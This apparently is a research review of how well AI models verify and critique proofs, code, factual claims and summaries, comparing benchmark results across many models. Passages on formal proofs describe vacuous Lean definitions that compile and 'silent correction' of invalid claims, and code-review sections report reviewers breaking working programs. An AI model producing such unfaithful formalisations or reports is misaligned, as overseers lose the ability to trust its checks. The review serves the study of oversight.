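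Kong and colleagues scored the verdicts alone, then the verdicts and reasons together. They used another model to compare each list of errors with the experts' notes. Balanced F1 is again the harmonic mean of the acceptance and error-detection rates.

| Model | Undergraduate proofs written | Harder proofs written | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected, counting reasons | Balanced F1, verdicts | Balanced F1, counting reasons |
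|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 64.5 | 48.9 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 40.0 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 40.0 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5-high | 53.3 | 46.1 | 78.4 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0 | 26.7 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 50.8 | 65.9 | 57.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 50.3 | 70.9 | 62.0 |
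| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 17.8 | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.5 | 28.9 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.0 | 33.5 | 91.5 | 55.2 | 43.0 | 68.9 | 58.5 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 27.0 | 16.7 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 30.7 | 55.0 | 46.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 2.2 | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 55.0 | 47.9 |

A model's skill at writing proofs was a poor predictor of its skill at judging them. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote nearly three times as many acceptable undergraduate proofs as gpt-oss-120b, but the two models judged proofs about equally well, and both missed more than 60% of the flawed ones. Switching GPT-5.5 from "high" to "xhigh", a setting that makes it reason longer, raised its undergraduate writing score by 11 points but left its verdict score at 76.0. In Hard2Verify, by contrast, more reasoning effort clearly helped the verifiers.

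GPT-5.5-xhigh scored 64.5 for writing proofs and 76.0 for its verdicts on proofs. The difference between these scores is not a GD gap, because the models all judged a shared set of proofs, which doesn't measure how well each model checks its own work.

### How this differs from a CD gap

When detecting an error counted only if the model gave the right reasons, the detection rate fell by 12.3 points on average. This resembles a positive CD gap, because the models' verdicts are better than their explanations.

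In this test, however, a model has to list an error to reject a proof, so the drop reflects explanations that were wrong or incomplete rather than flaws the model noticed but didn't report. Lucky rejections make the drop larger, as they do in FindTheFlaws. Poor reasons can only take credit away from a correct rejection, so critiques cannot score higher than verdicts here, whereas they did on addition in 2022.

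The scoring also gives partial credit for correct rejections: 1 point if the reasons match the experts' notes, 0.75 if the model finds the fatal error but misses minor ones or adds a few unfounded complaints, and 0.5 if the reasons are poor. GPT-5.5-xhigh averaged about 0.75 points per correct rejection (55.1 / 73.3). This could mean that it found the fatal error every time but missed minor ones, or that half of its explanations were perfect and half were poor. The first would be much more useful to a reader. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected few flawed proofs, but usually for the right reasons, and its average of 0.92 points per correct rejection was the highest of any model.

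*FaithSieve* (2026) also found that GPT-5.4's accuracy in judging olympiad-style proofs fell from 88.3% to 72.3% under a stricter test that required it to locate the first wrong step in each flawed proof.

### Better authors were stricter graders

The writing and judging tests share 31 of the harder problems, with 91 proofs to judge. On these, Kong and colleagues correlated the models' ranking as authors with their ranking as graders. The correlation was 0.784 for error detection when the graders' reasons also counted, but only 0.214 for balanced F1. It was −0.492 for the rate of accepting sound proofs, so better authors tended to reject more of them. GPT-5.5-xhigh was the best author and rejected more flawed proofs than any other model, but it accepted only 53% of the sound ones.

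The 0.784 may therefore reflect strictness as much as insight. Taking an ordinary average of the two rates instead of a harmonic mean changes the correlation between writing and overall checking to about −0.16. With only 11 models, neither this figure nor 0.214 is reliably different from zero.

On the full judging test, 94 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 95 wrongful rejections were over-strict, for example because it objected to a routine step that mathematicians usually leave out. Lenient models may also look worse than they are, because the benchmark counts a proof as flawed if it has even one minor slip. A model that sensibly overlooks a slip in notation is therefore marked as missing an error.

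Kong and colleagues argue that a model can avoid a kind of error as an author and still miss it as a grader. Only 2 of the 94 failed proofs GPT-5.5-xhigh wrote had structural errors, such as a missing case, compared with 25 of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted as a grader. This comparison doesn't establish their claim, because other models wrote most or all of the accepted proofs and may make such errors more often. Testing the claim would require knowing how many structural errors GPT-5.5-xhigh caught as a grader.

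### One model in three roles

Intern-S2-Preview-35B, one of the weakest models in the table, also helped select the proofs and became the basis of the automatic grader. Kong and colleagues had it judge each candidate proof several times and kept the proofs on which its verdicts varied. This filter removed easy cases, so the models, especially Intern, probably scored lower than they would on ordinary proofs. But it also removed flawed proofs that Intern accepted every time, some of which may have been the hardest for all the models.

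The researchers trained Intern as the grader, using about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. The grader receives a reference solution and passes a proof only if it accepts the proof in all eight separate readings. On 94 proofs held back from training, it accepted 79% of the sound ones and rejected 85% of the flawed ones, outperforming GPT-5.5-xhigh overall. Training it on the quality of its reasons, instead of on verdicts alone, had raised its error detection from 67% to 72% without lowering its acceptance rate.

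These error rates can't be used to correct the writing scores. If the grader caught 85% of wrong proofs, it would pass 15% even if every proof were wrong. It passed only 2.2% of gpt-oss-120b's harder proofs, so its error rates evidently vary with the author or the problem. If it misses more of the strong authors' errors, as Zhou and colleagues found for most verifiers, the table exaggerates their lead. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also approved the repaired proofs used in training, which may have biased the grader toward arguments like theirs.

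### How good small models are at grading

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) reach a more favorable conclusion about small models. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models with 20 to 122 billion parameters on three sets of human-graded olympiad proofs. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models also gave inconsistent verdicts more often when they judged the same proof three times.

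By contrast, gpt-oss-120b trails GPT-5.5-xhigh by 21 points on verdicts in the table above (55.0 against 76.0). Most of this apparent conflict comes from how the two studies average, since balanced F1 penalizes lenient verifiers much more than balanced accuracy does. By balanced accuracy, gpt-oss-120b scores 67.0 and GPT-5.5-xhigh 76.1, a 9-point gap similar to the one Naik and colleagues found. GPT-5.2, one of their two frontier models, scores 66.0 on the advanced proofs, slightly below gpt-oss-120b.

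The studies also agree that small models err mainly by accepting flawed proofs. In Naik and colleagues' tests, small models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models did, while the rates of rejecting sound proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Sometimes a small model repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, and sometimes it supplied a missing argument itself and gave the proof credit for it. One of the researchers' prompts makes use of the second habit by asking the model to repair the proof, then reject it if any repair was needed.

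They used Claude Code to search for a set of such prompts. Grading a proof with the final set takes 12 calls to the model. Five calls use a general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a different specialized prompt, such as one that checks whether each theorem's conditions hold. A proof passes if at least eight calls accept it. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about the level of the frontier models. Running the best single prompt 12 times worked less well, so the variety of prompts mattered as well as the extra computation.

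This is good evidence that small models can check olympiad proofs better than their first verdicts suggest. It is weaker evidence that frontier models have no advantage, because Naik and colleagues compared 12 calls to a small model with single calls to a large one. The prompts have also not yet been shown to help on doctoral-level proofs.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that cheap models are as accurate as frontier models at pass-or-fail grading when the judges have a correct solution. Having the solution probably saves a judge some of the work, but an overseer checking a new result does not have one.

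Partial credit is harder to assign. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to six olympiad problems and had models grade the 48 results from 0 to 7. On a scale of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, two experts reached 0.76. No model exceeded 0.53 unaided, and none reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme. Size again mattered less than one might expect. When each model's grade was the most common of 16 attempts, the open DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.64 with these aids and Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.45. The team also had models argue for every possible grade and then rate the arguments, which raised Qwen3.5-27B to 0.57, from at most 0.41 with other methods.

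### Errors that pass the graders

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) uses expert grades to assess models both as authors and as graders of proofs, so the models' scores as authors don't depend on an automatic grader. Five models tried 272 problems from upper-undergraduate and early graduate courses. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs, and seven models then graded them too.

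GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers consider the strongest judge, passed 38.0% of the proofs the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. A grader's overall pass rate can be close to the experts' even if it passes many flawed proofs. DeepSeek-V3's rate was the closest (72.2% versus 67.7%), but only because its mistakes largely canceled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts failed and failed 12.3% of those they passed.

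Several judges inflated scores most in combinatorics, where the models also did poorly as authors. Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs, for instance, passed on 27% of the combinatorics problems and on all of the differential equations problems. This doesn't prove that the judges understand combinatorics less well, because a judge that passes the same share of flawed proofs in every subject will inflate scores most where the most proofs are flawed.

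Two of the judges also tended to give higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a rule that used only surface features on one widely used set of graded proofs. They marked a proof wrong if the problem mentioned a triangle. Otherwise, they marked it right if the text contained a row of three dashes and wrong if it didn't. This rule was 65% accurate, more accurate than GPT-4.1. It worked because the models that wrote the proofs often failed at geometry, and the stronger ones happened to separate parts of their proofs with dashes.

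### Newer models on research problems

The newest models make few mistakes on easy material. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each proved all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* without an error. Testing how well graders catch mistakes in these models' proofs therefore requires harder problems.

*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) used eight research-level number theory problems with unpublished solutions. Participants, most or all of them working with AI, submitted 137 proofs. Mathematicians and three models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna) rated each proof as correct, partial or seriously flawed.

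The models agreed with the mathematicians on 66% of the ratings, with Sonnet highest at 74%. Always giving the most common rating would have matched 39%. The models rated about 4% of the seriously flawed proofs and about a quarter of the partial ones as correct, and withheld the top rating from 28% of the correct proofs. When each model first summarized the proof and its accompanying code and listed problems, it rated fewer faulty proofs as correct but withheld the top rating from 36% of the correct ones, so overall agreement fell slightly.

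These figures look better than those for GPT-5.2 Pro, but the problems, the proofs and the rating scales differ, so the comparison doesn't establish a trend. Also, none of the three models was its developer's flagship. The mathematicians used AI-written summaries and lists of problems in their reviews, which may have brought their ratings closer to the models'.

### What a formal proof checker changes

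If a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, no grader has to judge or critique the reasoning. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof as code, and a small program, Lean's kernel, checks that each step follows by fixed rules. The author can leave a gap with the word "sorry" or assume a claim by declaring it an axiom, but software can detect both. If the code passes without either, the theorem as written in Lean is proved.

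By late 2026 models were good at writing formal proofs. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a set of theorems to prove formally, four systems had a perfect score by 29 October, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost an average of 56 cents per problem. One participant in the Ramanujan Challenge submitted a complete Lean proof of one of its two open conjectures. Sorani and colleagues point out that to accept such a proof, a person has to inspect only the definitions, the axioms and the statement of the theorem.

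That inspection still matters, because Lean does not check whether the theorem in the code is the one the author meant. Of three other participants who submitted Lean code for the same conjecture, one had proved only partial results and two had never stated the conjecture in Lean. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes code that defines a "congruent number", a concept from number theory, as "True". The code compiles, but the definition puts no condition on the number. In another case, the definitions were right but the code covered only half of the theorem.

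Small omissions are harder to see. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The Lean version must require the set to be nonempty, since a function on an empty set has no maximum. Without this condition the theorem is false, so the author would at least find that no proof works. Adding an unnecessary condition is more dangerous, because the weaker theorem is still provable and Lean will accept it.

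In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often such translations go wrong. Their AI agent translated 227 university-level statements into Lean. The code compiled for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges agreed that it matched the original for only 57.7%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the judges rejected some faithful translations but rarely accepted an unfaithful one. Letting the agent see Lean's error messages made many more translations compile, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the judges' check.

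So reviewers need to judge and critique the statement rather than the proof. This can make oversight much easier, since a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, and a person can quickly confirm a critique such as "the set must not be empty". But AI reviewers may find it hard to tell what code establishes. In the Ramanujan Challenge, the three models wrongly accepted about 30% of the code that people had found incomplete or flawed, compared with 12% of the written proofs that people had faulted in the same way. This code included ordinary computer algebra as well as Lean. Here the summaries helped, halving the rate for code to 15%.

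A formal proof doesn't always show that the written proof behind it is correct, either. *FaithformBench* (2026) describes "silent correction", in which a model translates an invalid claim into a different, valid formal one. Lean then accepts the formal claim, and the original mistake goes unnoticed. Even so, formal checks of individual steps can help a model review an ordinary proof. When *FaithSieve* gave GPT-5.4 evidence from such checks, its accuracy in judging the olympiad-style proofs rose from 88.3% to 93.7%, and its score for also locating the first error rose from 72.3% to 81.4%.

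Some translations cannot be called right or wrong because the original wording has more than one reasonable meaning. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) instructs reviewers to give these cases a separate label and mark the ambiguous phrase.

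## Code: writing programs and finding their bugs

A developer tests a program by running it on a chosen input and comparing the result with the correct output. A proof checked by Lean's kernel holds for every case the theorem covers, whereas a test shows only what the program does on one input. The file-opening function described earlier would pass any test that did not try a folder with a name like "/safedir-old". Tests also cannot cover requirements nobody wrote down or show whether other programmers will be able to understand and change the code. In Bowkis and colleagues' terms, code is therefore crisp where good tests exist and fuzzy elsewhere.

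### How far tests can serve as an answer key

Research on code review mostly uses tests to decide which programs are correct, and the tests are sometimes wrong. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated a study by Jin and Chen in which models reviewed short programs labeled correct or buggy. In one part of the original data, the test files defined the checks but never ran them, so all 533 programs labeled correct passed, as did 252 labeled buggy. When Farrag made the checks run, 507 of the 533 passed and none of the 252 did.

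Tests that do run also miss defects. Farrag kept 424 "correct" programs that had passed the strongest usable tests, but 79 of them failed on valid inputs. One of these was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by a given number. For 7 it returned 6, although 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7.

Some of the models' apparent false alarms were therefore correct. When six models had to explain and fix any bug they found, they rejected 16.0% of the programs labeled correct, but only 5.9% after Farrag corrected the labels. The 5.9% figure may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that the models had rejected.

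Using a larger model to write tests may not help much. In an experiment in *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), a model wrote tests for choosing among 500 candidate programs per problem. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter test writer with a 32-billion-parameter one changed the accuracy of the choice by only 0.5 points on one benchmark and 1.2 points on another. The tests apparently didn't check the behavior that distinguishes some wrong programs from right ones.

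### A failing input as a critique

Anyone can check a critique that names an input on which a program fails. In one of Farrag's examples, a function is meant to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly calling itself. A Claude Haiku model pointed out that gcd(35, 21) calls gcd(14, 21), which then calls itself with the same two numbers forever. A person can confirm this by running the function, without trusting the model or following the rest of its explanation.

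*VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used such inputs and is probably the study on code that comes closest to comparing verdicts with critiques. It used 173 wrong programs that models had written for 76 competition problems. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. A model first judged whether the program was correct. If it said no, it had to supply an input and the correct output for that input. This counted as exposing the bug if the input was allowed, the wrong program failed on it, and an accepted human solution gave the stated output.

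| Model | Problems solved | Bugs detected | Bugs detected and exposed | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 48.7% | 54.9% | 17.9% | 37.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.4% | 62.4% | 45.7% | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.1% | 83.8% | 65.3% | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 39.9% | 15.6% | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 80.4% | 48.0% | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9% | 78.6% | 69.9% | 8.7 |
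| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7% | 82.7% | 75.1% | 7.6 |
| Average of all 12 models | 63.1% | 71.4% | 49.9% | 21.5 |

All the programs appear to have been wrong, so the verdict score that Bansal and colleagues call "accuracy" is an error-detection rate. Correct verdicts reached by luck also enlarge the drop, as in FindTheFlaws, so it isn't a CD gap.

The drop was smaller when the prompt included a hint that the program was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro exposed 60% of the bugs it had detected, but 73% of them with the hint, so it could evidently have explained more of them than it did. On average, models given the hint also exposed a third of the bugs they had previously missed. CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues' critic for human code reviewers, likewise caught bugs that their verifier had missed.

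Skill at solving the problems was a poor guide to skill at exposing bugs. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved far more problems than Sonnet 4.6 but exposed far fewer bugs. Bansal and colleagues ran each test only once, so differences of a few points may be noise.

On easier code, models that correctly reject a buggy program can almost always identify the bug. In Farrag's study, six models correctly rejected buggy programs 3,643 times, and other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified the actual bug. The proposed fixes passed the tests in 93.1% of cases. The programs were short and self-contained, with written requirements, so there were few places where a bug could be.

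### Discovering bugs and fixing known ones

The reviewers in these two studies had one short program to judge, but a software tester has to explore a whole product without knowing where its bugs are. Jiang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested models on this task in *GBQA*, using 30 small computer games with 124 known bugs. One bug lets the player make a key from two fragments when the game should require three. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, found 48.4% of the bugs.

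Jiang and colleagues compare these results with the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing known defects from written descriptions. Opus 4.6 scored 81.4% on that test. The researchers conclude that discovering bugs is much harder for models than fixing them.

That may well be true, but the difference between the two scores doesn't measure it. The two sets of bugs come from different software, and the GBQA score depends on how long the model may play. Opus 4.6 found 25.0% of the bugs in 50 steps and 48.4% in 500, so more steps would probably have narrowed the difference further. The list of bugs also began as reports by AI agents, which human testers then checked, so it leaves out bugs that no agent noticed. This probably makes the discovery scores too high. A fair comparison would have the same models find and fix the same bugs.

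Some of the paired scores are also mismatched. Jiang and colleagues compare GPT-5.2's 80.0% for fixing bugs with 22.6% for discovering them. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the 80.0% belongs to the model's "Thinking" version, but GBQA lists the 22.6% among models without extended reasoning. Gemini's repair score is for version 3.1 Pro, but its discovery score matches the one for 3 Pro. Repair scores have since risen, to 95% for Claude Fable 5.

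### Reviewing changes to real software

Code reviewers examine a proposed change before it becomes part of the product. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) collected 174 past changes to open-source Python projects that had each introduced a known defect. Four models reviewed every change, once in a single pass and once with rounds of criticizing and revising their own review. The best systems caught about a third of the defects.

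Comments could seem useful even when the reviewer had missed the defect. The judges rated 78.0% of comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, as useful, but it caught only 8.1% of the defects. A comment can be useful because it suggests handling an unusual input or making the code faster. A developer who reads only sensible comments may come to trust the reviewer without knowing what it missed.

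The usefulness ratings were also unreliable. Three judge models rated from 42% to 98% of GPT-5 mini's revised comments as useful, though they differed less on the share of defects it had caught (28% to 37%). Human experts found the classification hard too, and any two of them agreed on only 48% to 75% of comments. Each change has one listed defect, so a reviewer that reports a different real bug gets credit only for a useful comment. The four models could not run the code or use other tools, which probably lowered their scores.

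The best evidence on the models of autumn 2026 comes from *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested eight AI agents on 265 changes to software such as Firefox and OpenSSL, nearly all of which had introduced a security flaw. The agents could search the whole codebase and run commands, and they earned credit only for explaining the flaw's root cause. Scores ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6. GPT-6 Sol (76.2%), GLM 5.3 (74.7%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (74.0%) were statistically tied with Grok.

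In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong problem. One change to curl, a program for transferring data, left the code pointing to memory that the program would later release. All eight agents commented on the right file, but four reported that the program failed to release the memory, and the three GPT agents reported a logic error. Scoring by location would have counted these reports as successes, even though a developer who followed them would have looked for the wrong problem.

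Both this study and Farrag's included GPT-6 Luna. Its explanations of bugs in short programs were almost always right, but it correctly explained only 55.5% of the security flaws. The gap between noticing a flaw and explaining it therefore seems to depend heavily on how complicated the code is.

The agents also missed many of the same flaws. There were 23 of the 265 that none of them found, far more than Yang and colleagues would expect if the agents' errors were independent. The study doesn't measure false alarms, and a developer may have to read several findings to reach the right one. Grok's first finding identified the flaw in only about half of the changes.

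### Reviews that break working programs

A reviewer that rewrites code can also make it worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs for 116 competition problems, then reviewed their own and each other's. The reviewer could not run the program and had to return a final version, either unchanged or revised.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
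|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 broke 12% of Opus's working programs. In one case it replaced a correct solution with a different design that failed. Xiang and colleagues suggest first asking the reviewer whether the program needs changing, because their prompt may have encouraged needless rewriting.

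Opus fixed 79% of GPT-5.5's failing programs but only 30% of its own. This fits the finding that a stronger generator's errors are harder to catch. However, Opus had only ten failing programs, probably on the hardest problems.

Opus was right 91.4% of the time without seeing GPT-5.5's drafts, so when reviewing them it may have solved the problems again. The large gain from its reviews therefore does not show that it is good at checking. Having Opus write the program alone also cost about half as much as having it review a draft by GPT-5.5.

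### Larger and newer reviewers

Within a model family, the larger or more expensive model usually finds more bugs. In VIBEPASS, GPT-5.2 exposed more bugs than GPT-5 mini, which exposed more than GPT-5 nano. GPT-6 Sol explained 76.2% of the security flaws, while the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna explained 55.5%. The companies don't publish the sizes of these models, and models in the same family may also differ in training.

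In GBQA, Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters found 10.5%, 15.3% and 18.6% of the bugs without extended reasoning, and 24.2%, 33.9% and 35.5% with it. The smallest model with extended reasoning therefore found more bugs than the largest without it. In CR-Bench-v2, GPT-5.2 caught more defects than GPT-5 mini in a single pass (28.9% against 23.4%), but the two were about equal after revising their reviews (33.0% and 33.7%).

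Newer models have improved too. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol with the same software and reasoning effort. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and missed 4 that GPT-5.6 Sol found. This is good evidence of progress in finding a fixed set of flaws, but it doesn't show whether reviewers are keeping pace with the code that the newest models write.

Errors in the answer key can make a trend look better than it is. In Farrag's study, 79 of the 424 programs that passed the tests were defective. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only 3.8% of the 424, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Haiku 5.5, which looks like much better judgement if every program that passed is assumed to be correct. But 3.8% is about 16 programs, so Opus must have approved at least 63 defective ones. Even excluding the 29 programs whose only defect appears at the limits of what the computer's number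 formats can hold, it must have approved at least 34 of the other 50.

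## Facts, summaries and creative writing

A proof checker or a test can show whether an answer is right in much of mathematics and code, but there is no such check for summaries, stories or factual answers given from memory. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gap between generating and verifying, based on what makes checking easier.

A *computational* gap exists when checking a solution is easier than finding one, as in sudoku. A *factual* gap resembles the difference between recalling a name and recognizing it on a list. A model has to pick the right word from its whole vocabulary to name the capital of France, but "Is Paris the capital of France?" has only two possible answers. An *aesthetic* gap comes from taste, since people can recognize great prose without being able to write it or explain what makes it great. Such a judge can give good verdicts but not critiques that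 others could check.

### Recognizing a fact before being able to state it

To study factual gaps, Davidson and colleagues taught 150 invented facts to eight models, a smaller one (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families. One fact was that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari". The training text stated each fact in ten ways but contained no questions. As training went on, the researchers asked the models to supply the answers and to judge proposed ones.

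Every model could confirm the invented facts before it could produce them. The gap usually closed with more training, though not in the smaller Phi model. After further training on unrelated facts from Wikipedia, the models soon lost the ability to produce the invented facts. Their ability to confirm them declined more slowly and then leveled off, at a higher level in the larger models.

In another test, the researchers changed the answers in the training text. The models gave the new answer when asked the question, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to verify them. The text didn't include a statement that the old answer was now wrong, and news of a real change often leaves this out too. A model used to check a report might therefore approve an outdated figure.

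The test may make the models look better at checking than they are. The false statements that the researchers describe pair an invented cure with a real disease, such as malaria. A model can reject such a statement without remembering which invented disease the cure belongs to, and it can accept the true statement just because the two odd names seem familiar together. Checking by familiarity would also explain why the models accepted both answers after a change. Swapping the cures of two invented diseases would be a harder test.

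### Smaller models had wider gaps

Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on real closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The table gives averages over the three. The researchers define the "gap" as the accuracy of the verdicts minus the accuracy of the answers. The last column compares the verdicts with guessing, which would be right 50% of the time.

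| Model | Facts produced | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Verdicts correct | Gap (points) | Verdicts compared with guessing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 28 | +23 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 33 | +13 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | 39 | −11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 18 | +33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 20 | +32 |
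| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 31 | +17 |

The gap between judging and answering widens as the models shrink because their answers get worse faster than their judgments. GPT 5.4 nano has the widest gap and the worst judgments, accepting 71% of the false statements but only 49% of the true ones. Its gap therefore exists only because it gave no correct answers, often declining to try.

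On facts, the gap narrows from the smallest model to the largest while the verdicts improve, so a narrowing gap does not show that checking is falling behind. Comparing the verdicts with guessing is more informative, and in both families the larger models do better on that measure. Size may not be the only cause, because the smaller models learned partly by imitating larger ones.

Longer reasoning hardly changed how many facts the models could produce. A model can redo a calculation by thinking longer, but it can't work out a basketball score it never learned. When judging statements at a higher effort setting, GPT 5.4 mini accepted more true ones (91% instead of 71%) but rejected fewer false ones (43% instead of 54%).

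### Why trivia showed almost no gap

These results seem to conflict with those of Song and colleagues, who found a gap of less than one point when models filtered their own answers to trivia questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had seen those facts so often that they could produce them just as well as they could confirm them. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the scores, since even the best Qwen-2 model answered only 41.5% of the questions correctly.

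A more likely explanation is that the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues made up the false statements themselves, for instance by changing a basketball score by up to ten points. In the trivia test, the wrong answers came from the same model that checked them. If a model associates the wrong city with a country, that association leads it to name the city as the capital and then to approve that answer.

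An example from Davidson and colleagues shows how much the source of an answer matters. GPT 5.4 could give the score of a basketball game from around 2013 only half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores from that period and rejected 88% of false ones. Suppose two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. If the model's two verdicts are independent, it will accept the correct score and reject the wrong one 70% of the time, and do the reverse 2.4% of the time. The check works well because someone else has supplied the right answer, which may never appear among the model's own attempts.

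A second model is a less independent check than another person might be. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score 17% of the time, more than twice as often as they would if their errors were unrelated.

### Errors in summaries

Models can recognize summaries that are better than their own. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five model judges consistently rated human summaries above model-written ones for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, and so did people. These ratings don't show whether models can also point out what is wrong with a summary.

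*SummExecEdit* (Thorat, Laban and Wu, 2024) comes closest to comparing verdicts with critiques. It tested 22 models on 4,241 summaries, half of which contained a subtle error inserted by GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus. Both were also among the 22, so each judged some errors it had inserted itself. The models had to judge whether each summary was accurate and explain any error. GPT-4o graded the explanations, giving half credit for partly correct ones. Two of the researchers also graded a sample by hand and agreed closely (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The best model, Claude 3 Opus, detected 67% of the errors but scored only 0.49 out of 1 when it also had to explain them.

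The study includes two pairs of Llama models that differ in size. The acceptance rates below follow from the reported accuracies.

| Model | Errors detected | Sound summaries accepted | Score for detecting and explaining | Score for explaining when told of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 38% | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 93% | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 20% | 0.27 | 0.48 |
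| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 90% | 0.39 | 0.58 |

For Llama 3.1, the gap between how often the model detects an error and how often it also explains it shrinks from 60 points to 13 as the model grows. This overstates how much better the larger model is at explaining errors. The 8B model also rejected 80% of the sound summaries, so many of its detections probably came from a tendency to reject summaries whether or not they had errors. When the models were told that there was an error, the larger one's explanations scored only 0.10 higher, which is a fairer measure of the improvement.

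Size mattered even less in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which compared models' verdicts with human labels. Balanced accuracy was 71.9% for Qwen-2.5 7B and 73.2% for Qwen-2.5 72B, while Llama-3.3 70B reached 77.5%. The articles were hard cases on which earlier error detectors had often disagreed. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that newer and larger judges generally agreed better with human labels, though this varied greatly between datasets. None of these comparisons had models of several sizes check their own summaries, so they do not show how the generation-verification gap changes with scale.

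Human labels for summaries are also unreliable. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) rechecked 500 summaries that earlier annotators had marked as accurate. Using a model to suggest possible errors, they found real ones in 128 summaries. Two annotators working this way agreed on 88% of the cases they both judged (a score of 0.73 after allowing for chance).

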